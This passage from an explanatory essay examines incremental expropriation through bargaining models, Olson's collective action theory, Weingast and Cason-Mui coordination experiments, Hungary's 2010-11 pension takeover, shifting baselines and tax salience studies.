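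The size of the smallest unit also matters. In Diermeier and Fong's model, ten units can be divided in only a limited number of ways, so any series of proposals must end. Patient voters care about where it ends and ignore the bribes along the way. In Nunnari's game, the players can divide the money as finely as they like, so the series never ends and each bribe can be followed by a smaller one.

Diermeier and Fong call their assumption innocuous because real budgets also have a smallest unit, such as a dollar. That reason seems insufficient, because voters may need more patience when there are more units. Nunnari describes a related 2017 model by Diermeier and co-authors, which assumes that δ, the measure of voters' patience, is greater than 1 − 1/(b + 2), where b is the number of units. With 300 units, δ would have to exceed 0.9967. People who discount the future at 4 per cent a year would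 have to vote about once a month to be that patient between votes, and far more often if the units were cents.

Whole units and great patience do not guarantee protection, since Nunnari constructs an equilibrium in which a permanent setter still takes everything under those conditions. The 2008 draft also contains equilibria in which the setter chooses her partners at random and eventually gets almost everything. Diermeier and Fong show that these random-partner equilibria disappear if the voters can first decide whether to discuss the matter, which suggests that a right to keep property off the agenda may protect it better than a right to vote on each proposal.

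### What the models leave out

Taken literally, Ali and colleagues' result implies that a finance minister who controlled every amendment could take everyone's property in a single budget session. No democracy works like that, so something outside the model must restrain finance ministers.

Constitutions are one candidate. In all these models, the proposer may suggest any division, including one that leaves somebody with nothing. A constitution can forbid some divisions or require compensation for the loser. It could also give every owner a veto, so that nobody could lose anything without agreeing, but then a single owner could block any tax.

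Political parties can make promises last longer than one vote. The setter succeeds by winning support from people she took from in earlier votes, and a party that votes together for years can refuse her that support. Parties can also compete to replace her, whereas the owners in these models cannot dismiss a setter who is ruining them. But a party with a permanent majority could take from the same minority every time instead of rotating its victims.

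The models also assume a fixed sum that nobody can move, so they leave out capital flight, which limited what Argentina's government could collect. But owners who emigrate may give up their votes, which leaves fewer people to oppose the next proposal.

Finally, these models assume that everyone obeys the result of every vote. Anna hands over her 3 units without resisting, whether she has 100 left or 10. Real people who are close to losing everything may refuse to pay or take up arms, and the setter then needs police and soldiers who will enforce the vote. If she has them, she may be able to do without a majority, as Rákosi's communists did with their secret police.

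The models are also very small. With three owners, one changed vote is usually enough to defeat a proposal, and Anna and Ben could easily make their pact. A single vote would hardly ever decide the result among three million owners, and somebody would have to take on the work and expense of organising the others.

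## Why do scattered owners fail to act together against each step?

Suppose an owner with $200,000 loses 1 per cent of it every year, each time to a separate measure. The first step costs her $2,000. Resisting it, with a lawyer or a campaign, would cost $3,000, so she pays. Each later step costs her slightly less, so she never has a reason to fight. After 50 steps she has lost about $79,000. If other owners face the same costs, each of them would also resist only a step that took at least $3,000, and no step took that much.

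Like the retired teacher, though, she should compare the cost of a fight with her losses from the whole series. If she knew that the other 49 steps would follow, and that defeating the first would prevent them, she could spend $3,000 to save $79,000, which has a present value of about $38,000 at a discount rate of 4 per cent a year. The size of the steps therefore cannot fully explain why she does not fight. She may also be unsure what comes next, hope that other owners will do the work, or be in the habit of not looking far ahead.

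### Doubt and short horizons

Doubt about the future must be very strong to stop her by itself. If either all of the other 49 steps will follow or none will, she should fight the first step even if she thinks there is only a 3 per cent chance that the rest will follow. If she is sure that they will follow but unsure that she can win, an 8 per cent chance of winning is enough to justify fighting.

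The two doubts together weaken her reason to fight much more than either does alone. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the rest will follow and a one-in-five chance that she will win, fighting is worth only about $1,800 to her.

The owner also has to believe that winning once would settle the matter. A finance minister who loses a vote on one levy can propose a different one next year. If the owner had to fight all 50 steps, she would spend $150,000 to save $79,000.

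A short horizon would explain her behaviour only if it were less than two years. An owner who looks one year ahead expects to lose $2,000 and pays, but one who looks two years ahead expects to lose $3,980 and fights. Most people plan more than a year ahead for their own savings. People who manage other people's savings may not, such as a fund manager who expects to change jobs next year.

### Waiting for somebody else

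So far the owner has been able to stop the levy by herself for $3,000, but she can't in a country with a million owners like her. Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and is certain to win if it is funded. The first levy would take $2,000 from each owner, or $2 billion in total, so the owners as a group would gain far more than they spent by paying $10 each for the campaign. But an owner who gives nothing also keeps her $2,000 if the campaign succeeds, and her $10 will almost never decide whether it does.

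The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this problem in 1965. Olson (2008) explains in *Collective action*, a summary for a dictionary of economics, that the result of a campaign is a public good for the group, because nobody can exclude the members who didn't contribute. A farmer gets the higher price that a tariff brings whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of what he does for the group, and in a group of a million he gets a millionth. On average, the owner's $10 saves all the owners together $2,000, but her own share of that is a fifth of a cent.

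The people who gain from a levy may be better placed to act. If the $2 billion goes to 100 companies, each receives $20 million and can easily justify hiring a lobbyist. Olson notes that no major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and includes most of them, and that most taxpayers don't belong to an organisation that acts in their common interest. He cites Adam Smith's similar observation that merchants in a town combine easily while country people, "dispersed in distant places, cannot easily combine together".

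Olson argues that a small group can escape the problem by bargaining until everyone contributes, but a large one needs selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed. Unions have used closed shops and picket lines. American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives and insurance companies, and medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. An association of savers could similarly sell its members cheap insurance and spend the profit on lobbying.

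A very large owner can also solve the problem for everyone else. Someone with $2 billion in shares would lose $20 million to the first levy, so he would pay for the whole $10 million campaign himself. The million small owners would keep their money without contributing, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". Since a few people own a large part of most countries' wealth, there is good reason to doubt that free riding leaves owners defenceless.

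But the taker can respond by exempting the billionaire, perhaps through a relief for family companies, and he then has no reason to pay. Olson also argues that educated and well-established groups tend to gain access to selective incentives before poorer ones do. Together, these points suggest that the owners most exposed to incremental expropriation are small savers whose interests no longer match those of the rich.

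A determined minority might be enough, since the campaign would pay for itself in the first year if 10,000 owners, one in a hundred, gave $1,000 each. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that such a subgroup has its own free-rider problem, made worse by the feeling that everyone else is benefiting without contributing. Its members can't punish the other 990,000 by abandoning the campaign without also hurting themselves.

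Organisers also have to persuade people that the steps belong together. TsviBT's online essay *Sum-threshold attacks* (2023), about harms made up of many small parts, prompted a discussion of this difficulty. TsviBT wrote there that when a judge accepts only an account of every instance, the work of reporting the harm grows with the size of the harm. An owner who wants to show her neighbours that 20 dull fiscal measures form a pattern has to explain each one.

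However, a slow series gives owners time to organise, and fifty years might be enough. Olson thought that groups could overcome these difficulties with good leadership and favourable circumstances, though it usually takes them a long time.

### Robbing one group at a time

Free riding is a problem even when all the owners lose equally. A ruler can make joint resistance even less likely by taking from only some owners and either leaving the rest alone or giving them a share of what he takes. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ in this way. A ruler respects their rights only if it is in his interest, which depends on whether they would act together against him.

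For example, suppose two citizens, Anna and Ben, face the payoffs that *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) used to test Weingast's model. Each loses 1 unit by resisting, whether or not the resistance succeeds, and it succeeds only if both resist.

| What happens | Ruler | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler takes from nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
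| Ruler takes from Anna only | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Ruler takes from both | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the ruler takes from both, each would rather have 7 than 2, so each will resist if confident that the other will too. If he takes 6 units from Anna alone, he destroys 3, gives 1 to Ben and keeps 2. Ben now has 9 and would have 7 if he helped her, so he does nothing. Anna would lose another unit by resisting alone, so she does nothing either. Ben's inaction is enough for the taking to succeed, whereas voters in the majority-voting models have to approve it.

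Weingast's solution relies on repetition. Suppose Anna and Ben each promise to resist any taking, whoever the victim is, for as long as the other does the same. If either ever stands aside, they never help each other again, and the ruler takes from both from then on. By helping Anna, Ben loses 2 units now (7 instead of 9) but gains 6 in every later round (8 instead of 2). He should help if he values a unit in the next round at least a quarter as much as a unit today, as almost anybody would. The ruler expects both to resist and so takes nothing.

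The promise works only if Anna and Ben agree on what counts as a taking, and small steps make agreement hard because each one can look innocent. Suppose the ruler raises a levy from 1 to 1.5 per cent and spends the money on roads near Ben's house. Anna thinks the ruler has crossed the line, but Ben sincerely sees ordinary fiscal policy and does not resist. Anna then concludes that Ben has broken his promise, and the pact collapses. With a bright line, such as a constitutional ban on any levy above 1 per cent, both would know when to act, and each would know that the other knew.

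The same game also has equilibria in which the ruler takes from Anna in every round and nobody resists. Weingast's theory therefore shows that citizens can protect each other, but not whether they will.

### What happened in the laboratory

Cason and Mui (2007) tested this with students in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*. They let the responders, who were in Anna's and Ben's positions, tell each other whether they intended to resist. The messages were not binding, so in theory selfish players should have ignored them. But the share of rounds in which the leader took nothing rose from 7 per cent without messages to between 25 and 37 per cent with them, depending on whether the responders sent them before or after the leader's decision. Leaders who could read the messages used them to choose their victims.

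Cason and Mui's later experiment added repetition. They compared 378 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia with 144 from the earlier study. One student in each group of three was the leader throughout, and the other two were responders. The instructions were worded neutrally, without mention of rulers or theft, so leaders chose an "earnings square" and responders chose X or Y. Sessions lasted about 50 rounds. Some groups stayed together for all 50, some for eight, and some until an eight-sided die came up 8. In other sessions, students changed groups after every round.

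The table shows how often leaders took from at least one responder, leaving out the first 20 rounds while the students were learning.

| Groups stayed together for | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 93% | 75% |
| Eight rounds | 80% | 60% |
| A random number, eight on average | 88% | 53% |
| All 50 rounds | 67% | 44% |

Leaders soon learned to take from one responder at a time. In the first ten rounds, some tried to take from both, but the responders jointly resisted 69 per cent of these attempts. After that, more than 95 per cent of all takings had a single victim.

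Repetition helped less than Weingast's model might suggest. Cason and Mui's explanation is that responders can use past behavior to decide whom to help, but the leader can also use it to decide whom to punish. If Ben resists on Anna's behalf, the leader can make Ben the next victim and let Anna have the extra unit. Some students would rather see the leader fail even if they earn less, but they still have to worry about whether the other responder feels the same way.

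Leaders did punish in this way. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader kept taking in nearly every round, only the favoured responder resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader switched to robbing that responder.

To test the explanation, Cason and Mui ran extra sessions in which they shuffled the responders' labels every round, so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before. The favoured responder then resisted 30 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. This suggests that a secret ballot or an anonymous legal fund may help property owners more than a public petition.

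When responders could send private messages, the favoured responder's message mattered most. The two responders resisted together in at most 4 per cent of cases when only the victim promised to resist, but in 48 to 70 per cent when both promised. Victims apparently wanted to know that somebody with nothing to gain would resist with them.

These results are better evidence about dividing owners than about small steps, because the leader took 6 of the victim's 8 units at once. A victim who lost only a tenth of a unit would have had no reason to pay 1 unit to resist, and neither would a bystander. The groups were also tiny. Two responders who can message each other privately have a far easier task than a million owners, yet leaders who faced the same pair for 50 rounds still took from one or both of them 44 per cent of the time. This rate varied widely among the sessions with 50 rounds and messages,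 from 10 per cent of rounds in one session to 94 per cent in another.

### How many others have to join

With a million owners, each one's choice depends on how many others she expects to resist. *Political salience and regime resilience* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, Huck and Humphreys, 2023) models a large population in which each person either attacks or defends a regime. The winners punish those who took the other side, and the attack is more likely to succeed when more people join it.

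If people care only about avoiding punishment, the outcome is stable only when everybody attacks or nobody does. When both sides punish equally, a person should attack if she thinks the attack has a better than even chance of success. If failed attackers are punished three times as heavily as failed defenders, she needs a 75 per cent chance. The penalties in a tax strike are probably even more unequal. An owner who refuses to pay can expect fines if the strike fails, while one who pays suffers little more than embarrassment if it succeeds. Each owner should therefore wait until success is almost certain, which it never becomes if they all wait.

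The model also includes people who want to take a side for its own sake, and who feel this more strongly when the conflict attracts more attention. When attention is low, even committed opponents keep quiet. If the penalties are weak, a rise from low to moderate attention is the most dangerous change for the regime, because the most committed opponents resist openly regardless of the risk and others follow them. A small shock can then set off a great deal of resistance where there was none.

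Schweighofer-Kodritsch and colleagues write about threats to democracy, and their model takes attention as given. But a taker can presumably influence attention by choosing technical measures that journalists find boring. That would help explain why owners might put up with many steps and then revolt over one that is no larger than the others.

### How large a step should the taker choose?

The five conditions in *Salami Tactics* also suggest how a taker can improve its chances. It should make each step hard to undo, so that the victim can recover its loss only by starting a new and expensive conflict. A government could do this by spending a new levy on pensions, because repeal would then hurt pensioners. The taker should also be ready to call the step a mistake and withdraw it if the reaction is stronger than expected. Even a failed attempt helps it judge how much it can take before its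 victims resist. But if it moves too often or too brazenly, they will work out what it is doing.

According to the same article, states in a long rivalry tend to overestimate each other's ambitions, which makes the tactic harder to use. Taxpayers don't usually see their own legislature as an enemy, so they may underestimate its ambitions.

Small steps are not obviously the taker's best choice. A taker might make a demand every year of an owner who can either pay or leave for good. She would lose something by leaving, but the taker doesn't know how much. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023), a paper still marked preliminary, begins from a 2016 result by the economist Jean Tirole that the taker shouldn't raise his demand a little every year, even though he learns from each payment that the owner would probably put up with more.

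Suppose there are 900 owners, and their yearly cost of leaving ranges evenly from $1,000 to $10,000. If the taker demands $5,000 a year, the 400 owners with lower costs leave, and he collects $2.5 million a year from the other 500. If he demands $6,000, he collects $2.4 million from 400 owners, and if he demands $4,000, he collects $2.4 million from 600. He therefore starts at $5,000. A year later, he can still collect $2.5 million from the remaining 500 owners by demanding $5,000, or $2.4 million by demanding $6,000. The owners who have already left don't affect this choice, because they would have left at $6,000 too. He therefore makes one large demand in the first year and repeats it every year after that.

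Gieczewski then adds a small random shock to each owner's circumstances every year, which the taker can't predict. Suppose the shock can make the demand feel up to $500 larger or smaller. If the taker keeps demanding $5,000, every owner whose cost of leaving is below $5,500 will eventually have a bad enough year to leave. The rest will stay as long as the demand remains $5,000. What happens if the taker asks for another $10?

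An owner leaves only if she is among the 1 in 450 whose cost is within $10 of the lowest and also has one of the worst 1 in 100 shocks. The chance of both is at most about 1 in 45,000. Losing an owner who would have paid $5,000 a year forever costs the taker roughly $125,000 at a 4 per cent discount rate, so his expected loss is less than $3, against a gain of $10. Halving the increase would halve the gain but cut the expected loss to a quarter, so a small enough increase is always worth making. Once the owners closest to leaving have gone, he can make another increase.

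The taker therefore makes one large demand and then a long series of small increases, sometimes with further jumps in between. His pace depends on the size of the shocks and on his patience. Gieczewski gives an approximate formula for the case where owners ignore the future and the taker learns of each shock afterwards. In this example, a taker who discounts the future at 4 per cent a year would drive out about 1 owner in 400 in the next year. A taker who values next year's dollar at 80 cents, perhaps because an election is coming, would drive out about 1 in 40.

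But under fairly general conditions, every owner eventually leaves, and the taker then gets nothing more from her. He can never make an owner lose more than leaving would cost her. The model supports the claim that a taker can squeeze people slowly and lawfully even when they can emigrate or move their money, but it predicts near-total loss only for those whose cost of leaving is close to everything they have. A farmer whose wealth is all in land might be one of them.

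The taker slices because he can't tell exactly how an owner will react this year, so anything that makes owners more predictable also reduces the slicing. If he can see the shocks before he makes his demand, Tirole's result largely holds again. Gieczewski adds that an owner who understands the taker's intentions can draw a red line more easily, which also helps.

Gieczewski describes an older group of models that comes closer to incremental expropriation, in which each concession weakens the side that makes it. The taker offers good terms at first, and the loser accepts them to get the benefits of the early years. By the time the terms get worse, fighting is no longer worthwhile. This can happen without random shocks or any mistake by the loser, who may foresee the whole path and still prefer it to an early fight. These models would fit owners whose political influence shrinks with their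 wealth.

### Hungary's private pensions, 2010–11

Hungary is one example of a government dealing with many scattered owners. From 1998, part of most employees' pension contributions went into individual accounts at private funds, alongside the state pension. By 2010, the funds had about 3 million members and held assets worth roughly a tenth of annual GDP. Viktor Orbán's new government wanted to reduce its deficit.

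The Hungarian government's first step looked temporary. In October 2010, it announced that employees' contributions would go to the state instead of the private pension funds for 14 months. Members kept their existing savings and could return to the state system.

The second step followed within weeks and was much larger. In December, parliament passed a law that gave members until the end of January 2011 to say, in person at a government office, that they wanted to stay. Those who did not would move back to the state system, and the state would take over the assets in their accounts. Those who stayed would earn no further entitlement to a state pension, although their employers would still have to pay into the state scheme. About 97 per cent of members moved, and around 100,000 stayed.

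The penalty made it dangerous to resist alone. A government can deny 100,000 people a state pension fairly easily, but it would have struggled to do the same to 3 million voters. Staying was therefore much safer if most other members stayed too, and each member had about two months to guess what the rest would do. Members who did nothing were treated as agreeing to move, even if they only wanted to wait and see.

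However, some of the 97 per cent probably moved willingly because they trusted the state more than the funds, especially after the losses of the 2008 financial crisis. Those who moved also received credit in the state system for their years in the private one, so they did not lose everything. They exchanged property for a promise, and how much they lost depends on whether future governments keep it.

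The government took over most of a national pension system in about four months, in full public view and in steps large enough to notice. The first measure was modest and reversible, but the second succeeded because each member faced a heavy penalty for holding out and had no good way of knowing how many others would do the same.

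## Do people stop noticing losses that come gradually?

Members of Hungary's pension funds knew what the government was asking of them, but someone who loses 2 per cent a year may never realise there is anything to resist.

But "not noticing" can mean three different things, and an owner would behave differently under each. Suppose the retired teacher starts with $500,000, her returns just cover her spending, and she loses 2 per cent of what remains each year. She has $409,000 after ten years and $182,000 after fifty.

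An investor might not notice the loss. If someone asked whether she was poorer than a year ago, she would say no, or guess. This is easiest to imagine when markets are volatile. If her yearly returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, she would need about 225 years of statements to show, by the usual statistical standard, that a drift of 2 per cent a year was not chance. But she would be alarmed at once if a neighbour listed the measures behind the drift and added up their effects.

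Or she might notice every loss but judge it against the recent past, which is called a shifting baseline. In the fiftieth year she would correctly report that she had lost about $3,700 out of $186,000, and find that tolerable because she wasn't comparing it with the original $500,000. Reminding her of the first year's figure might change her view, but telling her this year's would not, because she already knows it.

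She might also know both figures but have grown used to being poorer, in which case neither reminder would move her. If she were really as content with $182,000 as she had been with $500,000, it would also be less clear how much the losses had harmed her.

### Forgotten fish and birds

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly introduced the phrase "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured later declines from there, so a long collapse could look like several moderate dips. Real frogs try to get out of slowly heated water as it becomes uncomfortable, contrary to the story popular writers prefer as an illustration of gradual loss, in which the frog sits in the water until it boils.

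A shifting baseline is hard to demonstrate. If an old fisherman remembers enormous cod and a young one thinks cod have always been their current size, the young man may have started from a lower baseline, or the old man may be exaggerating. Before treating a difference between old and young as evidence of forgetting, a researcher needs an independent record showing that the fish shrank, and has to check that the changes people describe match it.

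*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009) argued that conservationists often invoked the syndrome with little evidence for it. It also distinguished two forms: generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what older people saw, and personal amnesia, in which people forget what they saw themselves.

Surveys since then disagree. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species and found evidence of the syndrome. According to Anthropocene's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the baseline seemed to move with each generation, but only a few participants showed personal amnesia. Older people knew more accurately how far the house sparrow and the tree pipit had declined, and they were more willing to support action to conserve them. This last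 result matters most for property because it links forgetting to less willingness to act.

By contrast, *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* found that people's experience made no significant difference to how abundant they thought species were now or had been at their peak. Its calculations suggested that a larger sample might reveal an effect, but one too small to matter much in practice.

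If forgetting happens mainly between generations, a slow taker benefits when owners die. Suppose the teacher's daughter inherits $302,000 after 25 years and also loses 2 per cent a year for the next 25. She ends up with the same $182,000, but she thinks the family has lost 40 per cent of its money rather than 64 per cent. She could find the full loss in her mother's old statements if she kept them.

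### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Baselines can also move within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of posts about weather in each county and week with the temperature at the time, the average for the same week in 1981–1990, and the temperatures of the previous 15 years. Because some counties and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others, they could see whether people who had recently lived through unusual temperatures still commented on them.

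People commented more on unusual weather at first, but this increase faded when the weather recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the data, weeks 3°C colder than the old average initially drew extra comment, but stopped doing so after a county had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on unusually hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

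Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to climate projections for the rest of the century under very high emissions. The projected warming was very large relative to 1981–2010, but the typical year was only slightly warmer than the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years were cooler than it.

People's mood did not adjust in the same way. Moore and colleagues scored the emotional tone of posts that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of continuous exposure. People apparently stopped finding the weather remarkable without getting used to it. This supports the shifting baseline but is evidence against the idea that people stop minding, at least when the harm is physical discomfort.

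If the same rule applied to an owner such as the teacher, her sense of normal would be the plain average of what she owned between two and eight years ago. A steady loss of 2 per cent a year would then always leave her feeling about 10 per cent below normal. She would feel no worse off in the fiftieth year, with 64 per cent of her money gone, than in the tenth. If it took a 15 per cent shortfall to make her act, she would never act. But if the taker doubled the rate to 4 per cent, she would feel about 19 per cent below normal within a decade, enough to make her act. A moving baseline therefore protects a taker who keeps to a slow, steady rate much more than one who speeds up.

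That calculation borrows a rule about weather, and the rule may not apply to money. People post about what surprises them, so they may stop mentioning something they still notice. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* also points out that the study does not show whether the loss of interest changes what people think about climate change. And unlike weather, a levy has a sponsor whom owners can blame each time they pay it.

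Owners who notice every loss may still resist less if they stop talking about it. Each may go on resenting a levy but conclude that the others have accepted it. In Cason and Mui's experiments, students resisted together far more often when both had promised to.

### Yes-or-no records

How people see a gradual change also depends on how it is presented. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the rest saw one showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

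On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. This modest gap, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, appeared again in a replication with 440 people. It also remained when Liu and colleagues added a trend line to the temperature graph, so people had not simply missed the trend. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

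A second experiment with 398 people suggested a reason. Liu and colleagues asked them whether the data contained a sudden shift. Among people who saw the lake graph, 73 per cent said yes, compared with 56 per cent for the temperature graph, although the underlying change was steady in both. Those who saw a shift also rated the impact higher.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the illusion. Liu and colleagues wrote a statistical model that calculates, for each year, how likely it is that the data before and after came from different distributions. The model makes the best use of its data, yet it also found more sharp breaks in the yes-or-no records. A slow rise in temperature can pass for ordinary scatter around one average, but in a yes-or-no record the same rise looks more like a switch from one rate of freezing to another.

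Owners might make slow losses visible by presenting them as yes-or-no facts. A savers' association could publish a chart showing whether tax thresholds had kept up with prices each year. In Britain, the answer would change from yes to no when the freeze began and remain no, reflecting a real change in policy. A chart of the average tax rate over the same years would show a gentle slope.

Such a chart might also help owners agree on when to act, as Anna and Ben's pact required. People who saw the lake graph agreed more closely on the year of the supposed shift, and their answers had about half the variance of the answers about temperature. But if a loss had no real break, an association that charted it this way would be exploiting an illusion, and the finance ministry could fairly object.

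The experiment also counts against the strongest version of the idea that people don't notice gradual change. When people saw 80 years of temperatures on one page, they still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10. The main difficulty may be getting people to look at the whole series.

### Changing the pace in the laboratory

*How to subsidize contributions to public goods* (Offerman and van der Veen, 2015) reports an experiment in which people received a rising subsidy for contributing to a public good. The subsidy rose quickly for some people and very slowly for others. At an intermediate level, it had a modest effect on both groups. At a substantial level, people responded strongly if it had risen quickly, but still only modestly if it had risen slowly.

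So people can respond less to the same incentive if it arrives gradually. However, the subsidy was a gain, and people usually mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. The result may also have more to do with coordination than with attention. A sudden jump in a subsidy gives everyone a reason to expect others to contribute more from that moment, but a slow rise does not. If coordination explains the result, a gradual levy would weaken resistance even among owners who noticed every increase.

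Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, once seemed to show that people also tolerate wrongdoing if it worsens gradually. They showed 76 people pictures of jars that held about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject estimates of the contents. Participants earned more by approving high estimates, but risked a fine if a check found an estimate badly wrong. For some, the estimates jumped from $10 to $14 in the eleventh round, while for others they rose to $14 by about 40 cents a round. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the reported approval rate was 52 per cent after the gradual rise and 24 per cent after the jump. In a second experiment with 74 people, the reported rates were 43 and 12 per cent.

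These figures are no longer reliable evidence. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of data in papers Gino co-wrote, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino helped collect the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

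Some evidence also suggests that small steps can backfire on the taker. *Boiling the frog optimally* reports an experiment about how websites should introduce advertisements and fees. Participants did something pleasant, such as playing a video game, until an inconvenience interrupted them. They could put up with it or switch to something dull for the rest of the time. From their choices, the experimenters estimated S(x), the fraction of people who tolerate an inconvenience of size x.

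The theory behind the experiment assumes that people eventually get fully used to each change, so each new step annoys them afresh. A gradual approach can therefore drive away more people than a single large change. Suppose 70 per cent of people tolerate an inconvenience of size 1, and 60 per cent tolerate one of size 2. A website that goes straight to 2 keeps 60 per cent of its users. One that goes to 1, waits for everyone to adjust and then adds another 1 keeps 70 per cent of 70 per cent, or 49 per cent. In general, if S(x) is the share of people who tolerate a step of size x, one large step keeps more users than two equal smaller ones whenever S(x) is greater than S(x/2) squared.

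If 95 per cent had tolerated the smaller inconvenience, two steps would have kept 90 per cent of users, and would have been much better than imposing everything at once. A resistance threshold implies this second kind of curve, because nearly everyone tolerates anything below the threshold. But the experimenters generally found the first kind, where imposing everything at once keeps more users.

This is a weak reason to doubt that people have sharp individual thresholds. The experiment measured reactions to single inconveniences, so the effect of a series is only a theoretical prediction. Participants could also leave without help and lose almost nothing by doing so, which few property owners can do.

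### What an owner can look up

Neither the jar experiments nor the inconvenience experiment took money from people at different speeds, and the subsidy experiment gave people money. How far these results apply to property depends partly on how well owners can keep track of what they have lost.

Owners have a large advantage over fishermen because banks keep records. The teacher can compare this year's balance with that of any earlier year for which she has a statement, and if she has forgotten, her daughter, her accountant or a journalist can do it for her. But records only help if somebody consults them. American weather stations have kept good records for decades, yet Twitter users still seemed to judge the weather by the last few years. An owner is more likely to look, because the figures are posted to her and concern her own money.

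Her records also show some losses much better than others.

| Cause of the loss | What her records show | What she has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on financial wealth | A payment every year | The total, and what the money would have earned |
| Inflation | An unchanged balance | What the balance will buy |
| Cap on rents | The same house and the same title | The rent she could have charged |
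| New shares sold cheaply to others | The same number of shares | Her percentage of the company |

A levy is usually the easiest of these gradual losses to trace, though its visibility also depends on how the state collects it. Losses from inflation don't appear on a saver's account statements, so comparing them over time can falsely reassure her. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year and her account pays no interest, a balance of $100,000 is still $100,000 after 30 years, but it buys only what $55,000 bought at the start.

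A homeowner could correct for inflation in a few minutes with a published price index, but no index shows what her house would be worth without the rules that apply to it. Owners and officials could disagree about that figure in good faith for years, so a government that wanted to avoid attention would do better to regulate than to tax.

Noticing is not enough by itself, however. Savers after 1945 could often see inflation coming, but had nowhere better to put their money.

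Good returns can hide a loss more thoroughly than a shifting baseline. If the teacher reinvests everything, earns 7 per cent a year and pays a yearly levy of 2 per cent, her balance grows nearly elevenfold in 50 years. Each statement shows a higher balance than the last, and none shows the larger balance she would have had without the levy. She has not suffered expropriation, since she is much richer than when she began. If her returns then fell to 1 per cent, the same levy would shrink her savings. She would notice the fall, but after paying the levy for 50 years she might well blame the markets.

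## When do small takings provoke resistance?

The retired teacher would probably notice her levy if she had to pay it by cheque every December, but she might not if her bank deducted it each month along with its fees. Economists use the term "tax salience" for how visible a tax is to the person who pays it. American researchers have measured its effects on shoppers, drivers and homeowners.

### Taxes people don't see

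*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) reports an experiment in a northern California supermarket whose price tags left out the 7.375 per cent sales tax added at the till. For three weeks in 2006, the researchers added a second tag to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories, showing the price with tax. The prices shoppers paid did not change, but sales of these products fell by about 8 per cent compared with similar products in the same aisle and with two other stores.

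The shoppers generally knew about the tax but ignored it when they chose what to buy. When Chetty and colleagues surveyed grocery shoppers, the median person could correctly say whether the tax applied for seven of eight products. The teacher might likewise know about her levy and not think of it when she votes.

The new tags may have put some shoppers off for other reasons, but beer sales between 1970 and 2003 showed a similar pattern. Increases in excise tax, which is part of the shelf price, reduced beer drinking about ten times as much as similar increases in sales tax. However, buying less beer is not the same as resisting a tax, because a shopper can avoid the tax without anyone's help by not buying beer, while an owner usually has to move away or persuade other voters.

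In *E-ZTAX* (2009), Finkelstein studied how toll authorities responded to electronic payment. She collected an average of about 50 years of toll history for each of 123 American roads, bridges and tunnels, 87 of which had introduced electronic payment by 2005. Electronic payment made drivers much less aware of the toll. In her survey of 214 drivers on the Massachusetts Turnpike, 85 per cent of those who paid electronically misjudged what they had paid that day, compared with 31 per cent of those who paid cash.

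After a road introduced electronic payment, its toll rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have. Electronic payments levelled off at 60 per cent of the total after about 14 years. By then, tolls were 20 to 40 per cent higher than they would have been with cash alone.

Election years provide the best evidence that electronic payment affected toll-setting by making tolls less visible. When drivers paid cash, toll increases were about 75 per cent smaller in state election years than in other years. Finkelstein found no such difference once drivers could pay electronically. Cheaper collection might have given toll authorities other reasons to change their prices, but it would not explain why they stopped holding back in election years.

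Still, these tolls did not grow into anything like expropriation. They rose by an average of 2 per cent a year while inflation averaged 4.2 per cent, so they fell in real terms. Finkelstein warns that the effect could be reversed for taxes that take a larger share of people's budgets.

One of her smaller results was that there was no detectable difference in tolls between authorities that sent drivers a monthly statement and those that made them ask for one. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that good records will protect owners, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect. Handing over the money may matter more than being able to look up the total.

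### Homeowners and their mortgage companies

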